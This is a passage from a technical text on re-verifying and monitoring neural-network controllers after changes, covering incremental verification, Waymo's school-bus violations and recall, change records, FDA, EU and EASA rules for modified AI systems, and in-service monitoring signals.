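where m is the margin by which the old proof established the rule, ‖C‖ measures how strongly the rule depends on the outputs, and η is an upper limit on the size of the signal entering the last layer. For a cruise-control network with one output, ‖C‖ is 1. If the old proof guaranteed braking of 4.8 m/s² where the rule requires 4.5, then m = 0.3. With η = 6, any change with δ up to 0.05 is harmless to that rule.

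This could help after a repair like the one Sotoudeh and Thakur made to ACAS Xu, which changed only the last layer. Engineers could calculate the limit for each rule the network already obeyed and rerun the verifier only where the repair exceeds it. The formula covers only the network's output for a given input, though, so it doesn't replace a closed-loop check.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) deals with revised rules, where the network stays the same but the property or the range of inputs changes. Its method stores conflicts, which are combinations of conditions the verifier has found impossible, and the paper gives criteria for reusing them safely. A combination of ReLU settings that can't occur in one range of inputs can't occur in a narrower range within it, but might occur in a wider one. Correcting an assumption that was too narrow widens the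 range, so it tends to leave fewer conflicts to reuse.

### Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October after a media report of the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

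Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the older feature made the car drive on.

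The feature had been there before without causing this behaviour, so tests of the new prediction method alone could easily have missed the problem. A check of the whole system against the school-bus rule would have been more likely to catch it, especially if the check allowed for every prediction the software could make. These violations were found on the road, through school-bus cameras, a news report and Waymo's own monitoring, rather than by formal verification.

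Waymo's remedy changed the ranking of two rules so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over not blocking other vehicles. The company installed it on 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall for them on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district counted five violations between Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update and a memo of 20 November. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-run hours, but it refused. In early December, Waymo tested two cars with seven of the district's buses for four hours, and the district's transport director said two or three more violations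 followed.

Incomplete installation can't explain the later cases. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total in Austin to 24.

The January case had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus and then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

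Reranking the two rules couldn't have prevented this, because the car moved after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Engineers have to check the remote assistant's role as part of the system. One possible safeguard would be to keep the car stopped until a second assistant confirms the answer, though this would cause some unnecessary waiting.

There may also have been other causes. The district's transport director said that some cars hadn't stopped at all, but the recall describes cars that stopped or slowed down and then moved on too early. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of these happened before the August release, the new prediction method didn't cause them.

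In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo finished installing the fix. That is a bad sign, but it doesn't show the fix had no effect. The changed software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so a longer period afterwards could contain more incidents even at a lower rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

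Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. The company also says, in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Austin police have issued more than 7,000 citations for passing buses, only a tiny share of them to Waymo. A fair comparison would use violations per bus encountered, for both Waymo and human drivers.

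The recall fixed a cause that Waymo had identified, but its vehicles still broke the rule afterwards. The designers therefore need to track every violation of the rule, not only those caused by the fault they repaired.

### A record of each change

A written record lets later engineers see why the system behaves as it does and which results they can still rely on. This invented entry continues the cruise-control example:

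| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Counterexample | Gap 41 m, closing speed 20 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² |
| Confirmation | Reproduced in simulation; expert rejected the behaviour |
| Cause | Few fast approaches in the training data; wet-road braking overestimated |
| Remedy | Override added; network fine-tuned on counterexamples |
| Knowledge base | Version 3, full braking at least 3 m/s² (version 2 had 5 m/s²) |
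| Checks repeated | All rules, with the verifier's version, settings and time limit |
| Unresolved | One "unknown" result at closing speeds above 35 m/s; override stays on |
| Approval | Brake engineer for the new figure, head of vehicle safety for the release |
| Reopen if | Any full-braking test gives less than 3 m/s² |

The version of the knowledge base matters because a proof applies only to the version it was checked against. A network that passed under version 2 has no valid proof under version 3, even though its weights haven't changed.

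The record should also list what each component depends on. If Waymo's engineers had recorded that the feature for priority vehicles relied on predictions about other road users, anyone changing those predictions would have had a reason to retest the feature.

When a change relaxes a rule, the approver should understand the harm the rule guards against and should not have been responsible for getting the controller to pass. The record should include the approver's evidence, so that a later reviewer can judge whether it still applies.

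### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices get some changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that a manufacturer can submit the plan with the device. The FDA reviews both together, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new marketing submission for each one. The plan has three parts:

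- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them
- an assessment of their impact

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the protocol has to explain which parts of the model may change, what triggers retraining and how well the new version must perform. The manufacturer also has to verify that specifications it didn't mean to change haven't got worse, monitor the device in real use, and set criteria for going back to the earlier version. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, which covers the December 2024 version, adds that manufacturers should update public documents to show when and how they made each change and how they informed users.

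A plan for an insulin-dosing program might allow retraining on new patients' data as long as the safety layer still enforces the limit of 70 mg/dL. Such a plan would be harder to use for a repair after an unexpected counterexample, because the manufacturer has to describe the change before knowing about the fault. Planned changes must also stay within the device's intended use. For a change outside the plan, the manufacturer has to assess whether it needs a new submission, which depends largely on whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

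The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if it is made after the system goes on the market, the provider didn't plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

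A provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This can apply to a company that buys a controller and retrains it.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own sectors' rules.

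In European aviation, a manufacturer has to classify every change to a certified design as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability, operation or airworthiness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must approve most major changes, while an authorised design organisation can approve minor ones. Replacing the weights of a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions would probably be a major change. Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269 could make the safety case easier to update, but the manufacturer would still have to classify the change.

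EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers models that are trained before approval and then frozen, so a controller that keeps learning in flight is outside its scope. In it, EASA also asks applicants to collect in-service data and use it to check that their design assumptions still hold. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of formal AI specifications for aviation.

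U.S. federal law doesn't require a car manufacturer to get approval before releasing a software update, so Waymo's August release reached the road without a federal check of how it affected driving around school buses. NHTSA investigates after release and can demand a recall.

### What to monitor in operation

Where possible, operators should count rule violations independently of the controller's own sensors. If a car fails to recognise a bus's signals, its log won't show the violation. Austin's bus cameras recorded violations regardless of what the car had detected or how the remote assistant had answered.

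Violations are rare in a good system, so operators also need measurements that can give an earlier warning. For the cruise control, they can log the smallest spare distance, p − v²/(2b), on each drive. If it shrinks from one month to the next, the designers can investigate before it reaches zero.

The override rate is another early signal. Suppose the override intervened 20 times in 1,000 km of approval tests. Chance would typically move such a count by four or five, so 24 interventions in the next 1,000 km would mean little, but 40 would need an explanation. A sudden fall to zero also needs an explanation, because the override may have lost its sensor data. Engineers can check for this by feeding the override a simulated emergency while the car is parked.

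One clear failure of an assumption is enough to limit what the proof covers. If the specification says that full braking always gives at least 3 m/s² and a car with working sensors records 2.5, the proof no longer covers that road, even if the average over thousands of stops is higher.

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs, such as more night driving or a new group of patients. If the inputs stay within the verified range, a proof used to approve the system still holds, but measured results can change. For example, a heating controller that kept 95% of rooms comfortable in tests may do worse in a building with more people. Inputs outside the verified range are more serious, and the operator should count them separately.

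| Signal | Possible meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is broken | The remedy missed a cause or introduced a new fault | Protect users, then repeat the diagnosis from the beginning |
| An assumption fails | The proof doesn't cover current conditions | Use a more cautious fallback, correct the assumption, rerun the verifier |
| Inputs leave the verified range | The controller is acting without a proof | Hand over to the fallback, or extend the check |
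| The override rate changes sharply | The network, the environment or a sensor has changed | Compare logs from before and after the change |
| Performance falls but every rule holds | A rule or the override may be too strict | Review the rule and how often it restricts the controller |

Rolling back to the previous version is often the quickest protection, but that version must also satisfy the current knowledge base. If the designers have since lowered the assumed braking deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s², an older cruise control that passed under the higher figure may follow the car in front too closely on a wet road. They then need to restrict where the car can drive or use the cautious fallback until a version passes.
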